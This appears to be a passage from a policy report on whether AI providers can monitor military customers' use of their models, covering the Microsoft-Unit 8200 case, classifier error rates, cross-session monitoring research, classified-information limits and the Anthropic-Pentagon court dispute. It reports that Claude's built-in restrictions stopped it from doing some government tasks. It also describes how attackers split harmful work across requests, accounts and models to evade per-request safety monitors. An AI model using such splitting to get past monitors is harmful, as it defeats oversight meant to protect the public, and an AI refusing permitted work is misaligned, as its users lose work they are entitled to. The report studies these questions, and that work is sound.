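The case most like the Pentagon's involves a military customer that wasn't hiding its identity. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, which investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) describes the recordings as vast quantities of intercepted calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian dated the system to 2022, so it had apparently been running for about three years.

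Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after looking into the Israeli military's use of its products, the company announced that it had found no evidence of a breach. On August 15, after the new allegations, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

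On September 25, Microsoft told its staff that it had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the Israeli defense ministry's content. These records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including details about how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

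Reviewers can learn little from billing records alone, but these were useful because the reviewers knew what to look for. Heavy storage use in the Netherlands could have many explanations, but it was consistent with the allegation that a particular unit was storing millions of phone calls there. Microsoft had already been collecting those records and had not acted on them. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments.

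This is good evidence that a provider can enforce its terms against a military customer, at least when somebody else finds the breach, but also evidence against relying on the provider to find one. An AI company on a classified American network would have a harder time, because its business records might be classified and a source who spoke to reporters could go to prison. Leaks still happen, though, and The Guardian's sources on this story included people in intelligence.

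Cutting off the services may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

### How often classifiers are wrong

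A classifier for detecting surveillance or weapons work can flag an innocent request or miss a prohibited one. The threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI don't give the rate of either error.

Anthropic has published figures for a narrower task, blocking dangerous questions about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025, its researchers tested Claude on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick it into answering. Adding classifiers to block these attempts cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer system that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

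These are very good results, but they concern content, which a classifier can judge from the text more easily than end use.

Anthropic faced a milder version of the end-use problem with toxins. Two researchers in state-supported programs did work that could lead to new painkillers or new poisons, and Anthropic's biological classifier let most of it through, as designed. The company concluded that no classifier could allow the beneficial work and stop the harmful work when both looked the same. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Such checks would help less with the Pentagon, because Anthropic already knows who that customer is.

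Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but did worse when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. Separately, Anthropic's staff reviewed 30 days of activity connected with state institutions that the company considers adversarial. Even in this narrowed search, most of the roughly 35 research efforts they found were ordinary civilian science.

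The known cases do not show how many others the providers missed. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Those could be nearly all the networks on its service, or about 1% of them if there were 4,000.

The cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable or new. Investigators are more likely to catch people who describe their plans openly or reuse a suspicious connection, so a list of the people they caught makes such mistakes look more common than they are.

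A provider could learn more about what its monitor misses by having testers pose as customers and carry out realistic but harmless versions of prohibited work. If the monitor caught 30 of 50 tests, the provider would know it was missing a lot. A high catch rate would be harder to interpret, because testers can only try schemes they have thought of, and someone with access to secret databases may think of others.

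### When lawful work looks like a breach

The table compares a public service with a military customer. All the numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works. A session is one conversation or one job the model carries out.

| | Public service | Military customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Prohibited sessions | 10 | 10 |
| Share of prohibited sessions that the monitor flags | 90% | 90% |
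| Share of lawful sessions that it flags by mistake | 0.1% | 20% |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | About 0.9% | About 0.45% |

The public service has the same base-rate problem as a bank. Real breaches are so rare that a reviewer would go through more than 100 alerts, on average, to find one.

An alert about the military customer is only about half as likely to be correct as an alert on the public service. The customer has the same number of breaches in a hundredth as many sessions, so breaches are 100 times more common per session. But the false-alarm rate is 200 times higher, because much of the customer's lawful work involves targets, intercepted messages and files on individuals.

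The 20% figure is a guess, and the true rate could be much lower for some rules. A monitor that looked only for a model ordering a drone to fire might raise few false alarms. The monitor in the military example could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of lawful sessions if around half its alerts were to be correct. That is close to the false-alarm rates Anthropic has reported for its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons questions, but those classifiers don't have to work for a customer that lawfully asks similar questions every day.

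The provider could raise the threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more breaches. Suppose a stricter setting flagged 2% of lawful sessions and caught 30% of prohibited ones. Reviewers would get about 200 false alerts instead of 2,000, and 3 correct ones instead of 9. This could be sensible if the provider had only a few reviewers.

At 20 minutes per alert, one person would need about 17 working weeks to review the original 2,000 or so alerts. On a classified network, that person would need a security clearance and would often have to see the case file. Banks manage with about one report for every 25 alerts, but they can compare each payment with what they know about the customer. If an AI provider's reviewers can see only the text that triggered the alert, they may be unable to tell the 9 real breaches from the 2,000 false alarms even after reading every one.

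If ten prohibited sessions belong to the same surveillance program, catching one could be enough to expose the program. A monitor with a 90% chance of catching each session would almost never miss all ten if its errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. An automated program might send nearly the same prompt every night, and a classifier that missed it once would be likely to miss it again.

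## Splitting a task across requests, accounts and models

Thirty small requests can each look harmless to a monitor that checks them one at a time, even if together they make up a prohibited task. Banks have long had the same problem with cash deposits, and US law partly addresses it by having them add the deposits up.

### Adding up cash deposits

A customer with $27,000 might try to avoid the $10,000 cash report by splitting the money into three $9,000 deposits, which is called structuring. If all three arrive on the same business day, the bank must report the total. Going to three branches doesn't help, because the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* counts a bank's domestic branches as one institution. Cash deposited at night or over a weekend counts toward the next business day, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual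 for bank examiners.

A bank has to add up transactions only if it knows that the same person made them or benefits from them. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Owner* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in cash into his personal account and another $6,000 in cash later that day. The bank must report the $11,000 total if it knows he made both deposits.

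The daily total resets each morning, so someone who deposits $9,000 on each of 20 business days can put $180,000 into a bank without triggering a cash report. Banks therefore also have to look for patterns over longer periods. They must file suspicious activity reports on attempts to evade the cash reports, and this duty has no one-day limit. Twenty deposits just under $10,000 in a month are much less likely to be a coincidence than two.

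Structuring is a crime even if the cash is honestly earned. 31 U.S.C. 5324 (govinfo, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*) prohibits causing a bank to miss a cash report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. It rises to ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

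The offense depends on purpose, so a florist who takes in $7,000 a day and deposits it every evening has done nothing wrong, even though her deposits might look just like a launderer's. Adding up deposits also fails when the bank doesn't know whose cash it is, as when Da Ying Sze used other people's accounts at TD Bank.

### Monitors that keep a running record

Task splitting, which researchers call task decomposition, means dividing a job into requests that each look harmless. It can defeat any check that judges one request at a time. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a hacking campaign against thirty targets around the world that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers divided their work with Claude Code into innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

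Ready-made safety classifiers are poor at detecting harmful tasks that have been split into steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested several of them on such tasks. Given only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, the best classifier flagged 27%. Three versions of another classifier flagged 15% to 17%, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Even when a monitor has access to every step, it still has to identify their combined purpose.

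General-purpose language models seem to do this much better. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor designs on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. When monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations, one that rated each of the agent's messages separately caught 78% of the split jobs, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

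The monitors' timing was much worse. Even the best one raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the job in only about half the cases. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, during preparation. A reviewer who followed up an early flag might find nothing wrong and close the case. A late flag could still expose a surveillance program that runs for months, but it would be of little use against a single drone strike. The tests were also fairly easy, because one model wrote all the conversations and each job stayed within a single conversation. Pramod and colleagues say that good results don't show how a monitor would do against a deliberate adversary.

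Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that follows each user across many conversations. It scores every request and saves the user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A language model then reads those requests together and decides whether the user is doing something harmful. With one of the models the researchers tried, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% to 86%.

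The record helped most when a misuser's requests were mostly ordinary. When one in 100 of those requests was harmful, a monitor that used the record and was set to catch 90% of misusers was correct in 13% of its flags, so most were still wrong. A monitor that judged each request separately was correct in only 1.5% of its flags.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a checklist instead. Experts list the parts that a harmful project needs, and after each session a model ticks off any part that the AI's answers have supplied. The ticks stay on the user's record, and the monitor flags the user when enough of a list is complete. In a test on 336 scenarios, this caught 75% of the harmful ones. When the same model judged each session alone, it caught 44.6%, though its flags were nearly always correct.

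The checklist ignores the reasons users give because users can invent them. This makes sense for the criminal projects that Isak and Dressman tested, because few honest people collect all the parts. It would work less well for a ban on domestic surveillance. An intelligence office could complete every item on a surveillance checklist, such as location records, a list of names and a program to match them, while lawfully tracking foreign spies.

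Giving a monitor all the records at once may not work either. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, had a model read a complete log of many sessions. Its catch rate fell by about half on a harder set of tests, although the log was well within the length it could handle. A monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments held up better. The tests were small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and Azarafrooz works for a security company, but the result fits the success of the 30-request record.

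### Linking different accounts

Monitoring each user separately can miss a task split among several users. In 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests with similar meanings, regardless of who sent them. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and software then adds the request to the group it most resembles. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

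The researchers hid simulated hacking jobs among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81% to 87% of the jobs, and a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75%. Both wrongly flagged about 2% to 3% of the harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and fewer false alarms, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the other caught 55%. Prohibited use on a government network could be far rarer than in either test.

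Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed in *TwinGate* that the monitor doesn't know who sent any of the requests. They trained software to recognize that requests on different subjects could belong to the same harmful job. It flagged at least one request in 76% of the harmful jobs in their test, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. But the software learned from thousands of harmful jobs based on public collections. A provider has no such collection of forbidden surveillance jobs from classified networks, so it would have to make up its examples.

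Linking requests to people should be easier on a classified network than on a public service. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that providers might one day use identity checks like those banks use to stop misusers from switching accounts. People with access to classified networks have already passed much stricter checks.

Grouping requests by meaning would be harder. Hundreds of analysts in an intelligence agency could be asking similar questions about phone records for lawful reasons, and the monitor might put all their questions into one large, suspicious-looking group.

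### How weak signals add up

Linking requests can make misuse much easier to detect. Suppose that 1 job in 100,000 is prohibited, and that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as common in prohibited jobs as in permitted ones. Each request of that kind multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.5. If the signals are independent, 30 such requests linked together multiply the odds by 1.5 to the 30th power, or about 192,000. This raises the odds of misuse from 1:99,999 to about 1.9:1, a probability of about 66%.

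Suppose five people split the same job across five accounts, with six requests each, and a monitor examines each account separately. Six requests multiply the odds by only about 11, so the probability of misuse in each account is still about 1 in 9,000. If the monitor raised alerts at that level, almost everyone it flagged would be innocent.

The benefit depends heavily on how strong each signal is:

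| Each request multiplies the odds by | Probability after 6 requests | Probability after 30 linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 1 in 9,000 | About 66% |
| 1.2 | About 1 in 33,000 | About 1 in 420 |
| 1.05 | About 1 in 75,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |

The bottom row may be more accurate for an office that lawfully analyzes phone locations all day. A permitted job there is almost as likely to produce a request for help with location data as a prohibited one, so linking 30 such requests would give the monitor very little information.

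Real signals also overlap. If an analyst asks 30 questions about one spreadsheet, the last question adds little evidence beyond the first few. If the 30 requests provided only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the probability of misuse would be about 1 in 1,700, even if each of those ten multiplied the odds of misuse by 1.5. Linked records can also count in the analyst's favor, for example if one contains the case number of an approved investigation into a foreign agent.

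### Work that arrives already divided

These studies mostly concern attackers who split a task to hide it, but government work can reach a model in pieces even when nobody is hiding anything.

Agencies divide work by office and by clearance, and people who do secret work usually learn only what their own task requires. Suppose one office buys phone-location records from a broker, another removes the duplicates, and a third writes software to match records. A fourth, with a higher clearance, compares the results with a list of names and writes reports. Each office asks a model for help with its own part, and the official who ordered the program may never have typed a prompt. Only the fourth office's requests look much like surveillance, and they may not mention where the records came from or whether the people are Americans.

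This division also makes the contract harder to enforce. OpenAI's amendment rules out "deliberate" tracking of Americans, but the people who removed the duplicates may not know they were helping to track anyone. A contract could forbid splitting a job to get around the rules, as the law on structuring does for cash transactions, but such a ban wouldn't cover these offices because they divided the work for ordinary reasons.

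Software agents divide the work further. Isak and Dressman note that the most capable AI systems are now groups of specialized agents that delegate to one another. An analyst might give one instruction to a planning agent, which tells a second agent to search a database and a third to write code. Each agent may receive only the information it needs for its step, so one instruction can leave dozens of fragments in different logs. Even a complete log of an agent's actions may be hard to interpret. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors did worse on computer tasks than on ordinary harmful prompts, probably because single low-level actions lack context. The planning agent's log would be the most useful, but that agent might run on another company's model.

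The Pentagon also uses several providers at once. On GenAI.mil, an analyst could translate a set of messages with Gemini and then ask ChatGPT to rank the people who wrote them. Google would have a record of a translation job, and OpenAI would have a record of a ranking of people whose messages might already be in English. Isak and Dressman argue for monitoring that doesn't depend on which company supplies the model, though their concern is that attackers could choose the weakest model for each step.

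An ordinary division of labor is in one way easier to monitor than deliberate splitting. Nobody has disguised the pieces, so they may share a project name, a file or a case number. Software could use these details to link requests from different offices, probably with fewer mistakes than if it grouped them by meaning. But it would need access to records from every office and provider involved.

### Who could hold the joined record

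Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists past interactions with the same user and with other users among the records that could help detect misuse. But even a provider that could read its logs on a classified network would see only the requests sent to its own models.

A contractor whose platform offers several models could link requests across all of them. Palantir, for example, might be able to do this within Maven. The contractor would still miss work done on other systems, and it would be monitoring its own customer.

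The Pentagon is in the best position to link requests across accounts and models, because it controls the networks and has the case files that explain them. But it is also the party that might be breaking the contract, so a provider would learn of a breach from the Pentagon's records only if the Pentagon reported itself or let someone else inspect them.

An independent office could collect records from all the providers, much as FinCEN collects reports from banks. Secrecy rules and customer contracts would limit what the providers could send. If the providers sent only alerts, the office would miss many split jobs. In the example with five accounts, no account looks suspicious enough to trigger an alert, so the office would have no records to combine. It would also need the signals too weak to trigger alerts, which come mostly from innocent work.

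The joined record would be dangerous. Agencies separate their offices' work partly so that one spy or stolen password exposes only some of it. A foreign intelligence service that obtained prompts from every office could learn whom the United States was watching and what it hadn't yet found out. The record could also gather Americans' names and locations from many files into one searchable place, which is much of what the ban on mass surveillance is meant to prevent. Managers could use the record to watch their analysts, including one who was collecting evidence for a complaint.

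Whoever held the record could reduce these dangers by storing less. The checklist method doesn't need to keep the text of past requests. Sun and colleagues say that keeping users' data indefinitely violates privacy principles. Their monitor stores a numerical summary of each request and merges similar summaries. It worked nearly as well when it held only one entry for every four requests.

Deleting old records would make tasks spread over months harder to detect. Under the 30-day retention limit that AWS sets for its commercial Bedrock service, a program that took one step every two months would never have two steps on record at once. A reviewer also couldn't tell from a tick or a numerical summary whether the people in a file were Americans, and would have to ask each office for the original requests and the files behind them.

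## Customer confidentiality and who may be told

Secrecy rules control who may read a prompt and, separately, whom the reader may tell about it. An OpenAI engineer could be allowed to read every prompt on a classified network and still commit a crime by describing one to OpenAI's chief executive.

### Who may look

The US government classifies information by how much its release could harm national security. Under the executive order that has governed the system since 2009, releasing Secret information could cause "serious damage", and releasing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". To read classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life, and a need to know the particular item. The most sensitive projects also keep their own lists of approved people.

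The order defines need-to-know as a decision by the executive branch that someone requires the information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer who reads prompts to find out why a server is slow is helping with such a function. If the same engineer reads them to check whether the Pentagon is keeping its promises to OpenAI, an official could argue that the check serves OpenAI rather than the government. A contract could settle the question by making compliance review part of the engineer's job. The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract may do this, but it is redacted.

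Businesses get confidentiality from their contracts. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after it responds. It can still run a classifier while handling each request, and it may keep the score. But if the score is high, a reviewer has no text to read and can't tell a prohibited use from a false alarm.

Law firms, hospitals and banks have good reasons to ask for zero retention. A provider can't lose records it doesn't have, or hand them over in a lawsuit. In 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times was suing it over copyright. The order didn't affect business customers with zero retention.

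### The case for keeping providers out

The Pentagon has stronger reasons than a law firm to keep its prompts secret. Suppose an analyst asks a model to translate a phone call between two Iranian officers. The prompt reveals that the United States can listen to that phone. If Iran found out, the officers would change phones, and anyone who had planted a listening device might be killed. Similarly, a question about the depth of a harbor could reveal a planned landing.

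Records without any text can be sensitive too. If a military command that usually sends 2,000 requests a night suddenly sends 60,000, something is probably about to happen. Records that are harmless on their own can also become secret when combined, and the classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation for that reason.

A provider that kept such records would be an obvious target for spies. In 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into several American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. The companies held that information only because the law required them to help with wiretaps, and China could have used it to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

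The Pentagon must also consider the provider's own staff. AI companies employ many foreign nationals and many people who object to military work, and some of them might leak a prompt out of conscience. A provider that sells to several governments might also learn things about one that another wants to know.

These are good reasons to limit how many people can read the logs and to make them do so inside the classified network, but weaker reasons to exclude the provider's staff entirely. More than a million people hold Top Secret clearances, many of them contractors, and companies such as Palantir already handle the data that goes into the prompts. Having five cleared reviewers read logs in a room the Pentagon controls would add some risk, but much less than keeping a copy of the logs in San Francisco.

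### Following one alert

Suppose OpenAI has a cleared reviewer inside a classified cloud region. A classifier flags a job in which an agent has been matching phone-location records with the names of 40,000 people in Ohio. The reviewer reads the log and concludes that the job probably breaches the ban on domestic surveillance.

The easiest person for an OpenAI reviewer to tell is a Pentagon official, such as the contracting officer who manages the agreement. The official may be able to resolve the concern within minutes, for example by showing that the names are invented and the job is a test. But if senior people approved the program, the reviewer will only have alerted them that OpenAI noticed it.

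The reviewer could also tell someone at OpenAI. A company that holds a facility clearance, as Anthropic did, must have a senior manager who is cleared to the same level, so at least one executive should be eligible to hear the details. The executive would also require a need-to-know, which the Pentagon could dispute, and the two would have to talk in a secure room.

Uncleared executives can't hear the details, even if they run the company. The reviewer could ask a Pentagon security officer to approve an unclassified sentence, such as "we have an unresolved compliance concern". The executives could legally act on that sentence by demanding a meeting, declining to renew the contract or trying to end it. But they would risk a very large contract without knowing whether the concern was a mass surveillance program or a typing error. They also couldn't explain the decision to their board.

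An AI provider that needed a secret log to prove a breach might get no relief in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided a dispute between the Navy and two companies over a canceled stealth aircraft, in which the companies' defense depended on state secrets. The Court held that if secrecy prevents judges from deciding such a dispute, both sides stay where they were before the suit.

The reviewer also has channels outside the chain of command:

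- **The Pentagon's inspector general**, who investigates fraud, waste and abuse, has secure ways to receive classified complaints.
- **Congress's intelligence committees** can receive them too. Under a 1998 law, an employee of a contractor to one of the Pentagon's main intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its security instructions.
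- **Other recipients** named in the main whistleblower law for Pentagon contractors include members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office and contract managers. Contractors to intelligence agencies come under a separate law with a shorter list.

These laws forbid retaliation against the employee, but the contractor law creates no new right to disclose classified information. The executive branch has long said that employees need authorization to share it even with Congress. The reviewer would have to find out which law applied and which recipient had the right clearance, and would be wise to hire a lawyer with a security clearance first. Someone who gave the log to a newspaper could go to prison for up to ten years under the Espionage Act.

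Another problem is that these channels exist mainly to report illegality and serious mismanagement, and a prohibited use may be neither. If the Pentagon bought the Ohio records lawfully, as its lawyers would probably argue, an inspector general could conclude that nobody had broken the law and close the case, even though the use had breached Anthropic's red line. OpenAI's terms fit the channels a little better because they rely more on existing law, but the reviewer would still have to convince an investigator that a broken promise to a company was worth pursuing.

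The whistleblower laws also protect only individuals. OpenAI can't fire its reviewer for speaking up, but these laws don't prevent the Pentagon from ending its contract with the company.

### When the customer is also the government

A bank that becomes suspicious of a customer sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury and is not allowed to tell the customer. An AI provider's reviewer, by contrast, can easily tell only the customer. Here the customer is the Pentagon, which also decides who else may know because it controls the classification of its own operations.

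The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent of the Pentagon than a contracting officer is, but less independent of it than FinCEN is of a drug dealer. By law, the Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's investigation that needs access to operational plans or intelligence if the secretary decides national security requires it. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

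The route to Congress has also failed in practice, at least for a while. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence, on advice from the Justice Department, didn't forward it within the required seven days. The committees got it about six weeks after the officer filed it, largely because the inspector general had told them it existed. That is a fairly good result for the channel, but the complaint concerned a well-documented phone call and attracted enormous public attention, which a technical complaint about a database job might not.

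Congress is the most independent recipient, since it can hold hearings and cut off funding. But members who learn a secret can find it hard to use. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall of the Senate Intelligence Committee warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act, but they couldn't say publicly what that interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, leaked documents about the collection of phone records.

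An AI provider could therefore have an excellent monitor and an honest reviewer, and its executives might still never learn enough to enforce the contract. The reviewer's report could help inside the government, for instance if it led an inspector general to stop the program, but the company might not hear about that either.

### The question about Venezuela

A provider that can't see the logs can still ask how a customer used its model, as Anthropic apparently asked Palantir after the Maduro raid in Venezuela. The Pentagon later cited this question as one of its reasons for excluding Anthropic.

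The Pentagon's account comes mainly from Emil Michael. In a March 2 memo quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations". He listed this last among the things that had increased the risk, after Anthropic's contract terms, its supposed demand for "an approval role" in operations and its statements to the press. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he also wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

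According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic suggested in the appeals case that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. But news articles that Anthropic itself put into the record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in capturing Maduro. The link to Venezuela comes from these articles, because Michael's court declaration didn't name the operation or the executive.

Michael weakened his own case by writing in his memo that the use was "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Anthropic evidently agreed, since Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. Michael also identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. This suggests that the Pentagon treated the question itself as a warning sign, even though both sides thought the use was permitted.

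The D.C. Circuit's opinion refers to a dispute over an "ongoing" overseas operation, while The Wall Street Journal reported that the Anthropic employee's question came after the raid. If Maduro was already in custody, the question could hardly have disrupted his capture, though related operations may have been continuing.

### What the appeals court decided

On September 25, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in No. 26-1049, a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act lets agencies exclude technology that poses a "supply chain risk". The opinion quotes the act's definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "extract data" from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

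Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition doesn't require a bad motive. The court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it so as to deny its use.

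The majority had some evidence that this could affect the government's work. It said that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

Anthropic argued that it couldn't reach a model after delivering it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different in three months. The majority's reply is reasonable. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

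Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" with the terms around it in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She thought Congress didn't intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Axios reported that she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

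The California ruling of August 27 reached the opposite result, partly because it concerned an older, narrower law. That law covers only the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the district court held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with this conclusion under that law.

The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The California court found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government in public. Judge Rita Lin found Michael's claim that the company was an unacceptable threat hard to reconcile with his email to Anthropic the day after the formal designation, which said "I think we are very close here" on a contract. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of Anthropic's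 views on AI safety.

If the D.C. Circuit is right about the cause, the Venezuela question alone probably wasn't enough to get Anthropic excluded. A company that had accepted "any lawful use" might have asked the same question and kept its contract. But a company's lawyers would have trouble promising that outcome to a reviewer who wanted to call Palantir, because the majority listed the episode among the facts supporting the exclusion and was willing to defer heavily to the Pentagon. When the same three judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

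Anthropic argues in its October 13 petition for a rehearing that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats. Morse predicts a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20, and the panel's ruling remains in force.

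### Observing and interfering

The government's main argument is that armed forces can't depend on a supplier that has a veto. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, argues that a company can't expect the benefits of being built into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (post quoted in MeriTalk).

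This argument is strong when it concerns a power to stop the model or change what it does. A commander who plans a rescue around a model needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but they can't remove Amodei. The Pentagon can also reasonably refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes.

The power to observe how a model is used is separate from the power to control it, and either can exist without the other. A reviewer who finds a prohibited strike in last month's logs can't delay it or overrule the officer who ordered it. Claude Gov's monitor could record uses but not block them, and Anthropic could shape the next version without seeing how the Pentagon used the current one.

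The military could reply that observing leads to interfering. A provider that learned about a use it disliked could threaten to withhold its next model, and on Katsas's reasoning the old one would soon be out of date. Its executives might also tell Congress or resign in protest. This objection is serious because a provider wants to detect breaches so that it can act on them.

But the provider could accept limits on what it does with the information, such as by promising to keep supplying the current model for a year after reporting a breach. That would give the Pentagon time to find another supplier, and no operation would depend on how the dispute was resolved. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it didn't want Anthropic's terms. The provider would still have some leverage, but much less than a veto would give it.

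Neither court ruled on whether a provider may watch without interfering. The D.C. Circuit majority focused almost entirely on interference, namely refusals, training and the possibility that Claude would stop working. It treated the company's question about the overseas operation as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working, which blurs the distinction between finding out what happened and interfering. The California court distinguished the question from any attempt to stop the operation, but it didn't hold that a provider has a right to ask.

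The 2018 law could be a problem even for a monitor that only watches. Its definition includes extracting data and surveilling a system, and the majority held that motive doesn't matter. A future secretary could argue that a monitor sending alerts about military prompts to OpenAI fits that definition. The argument would be weaker if the Pentagon had agreed to the monitor in writing, because it would be calling something a threat after approving it. Still, the Pentagon's contractors had accepted terms that included Anthropic's usage limits, and the majority counted Anthropic's enforcement of those limits as a risk. Henderson's reading, which requires deception, would protect a monitor that the provider had openly disclosed.

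Providers could reduce the danger by negotiating, before they sign, a right to ask questions. The contract could name a cleared official who must answer, set a deadline and state that a question isn't an objection. With such a clause, Anthropic's employee would have had someone to ask besides a counterpart at Palantir, and the Pentagon would have found it harder to present the question as a threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A company that fears such punishment may be reluctant to ask for the clause.

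## Customer statements and outside inspections

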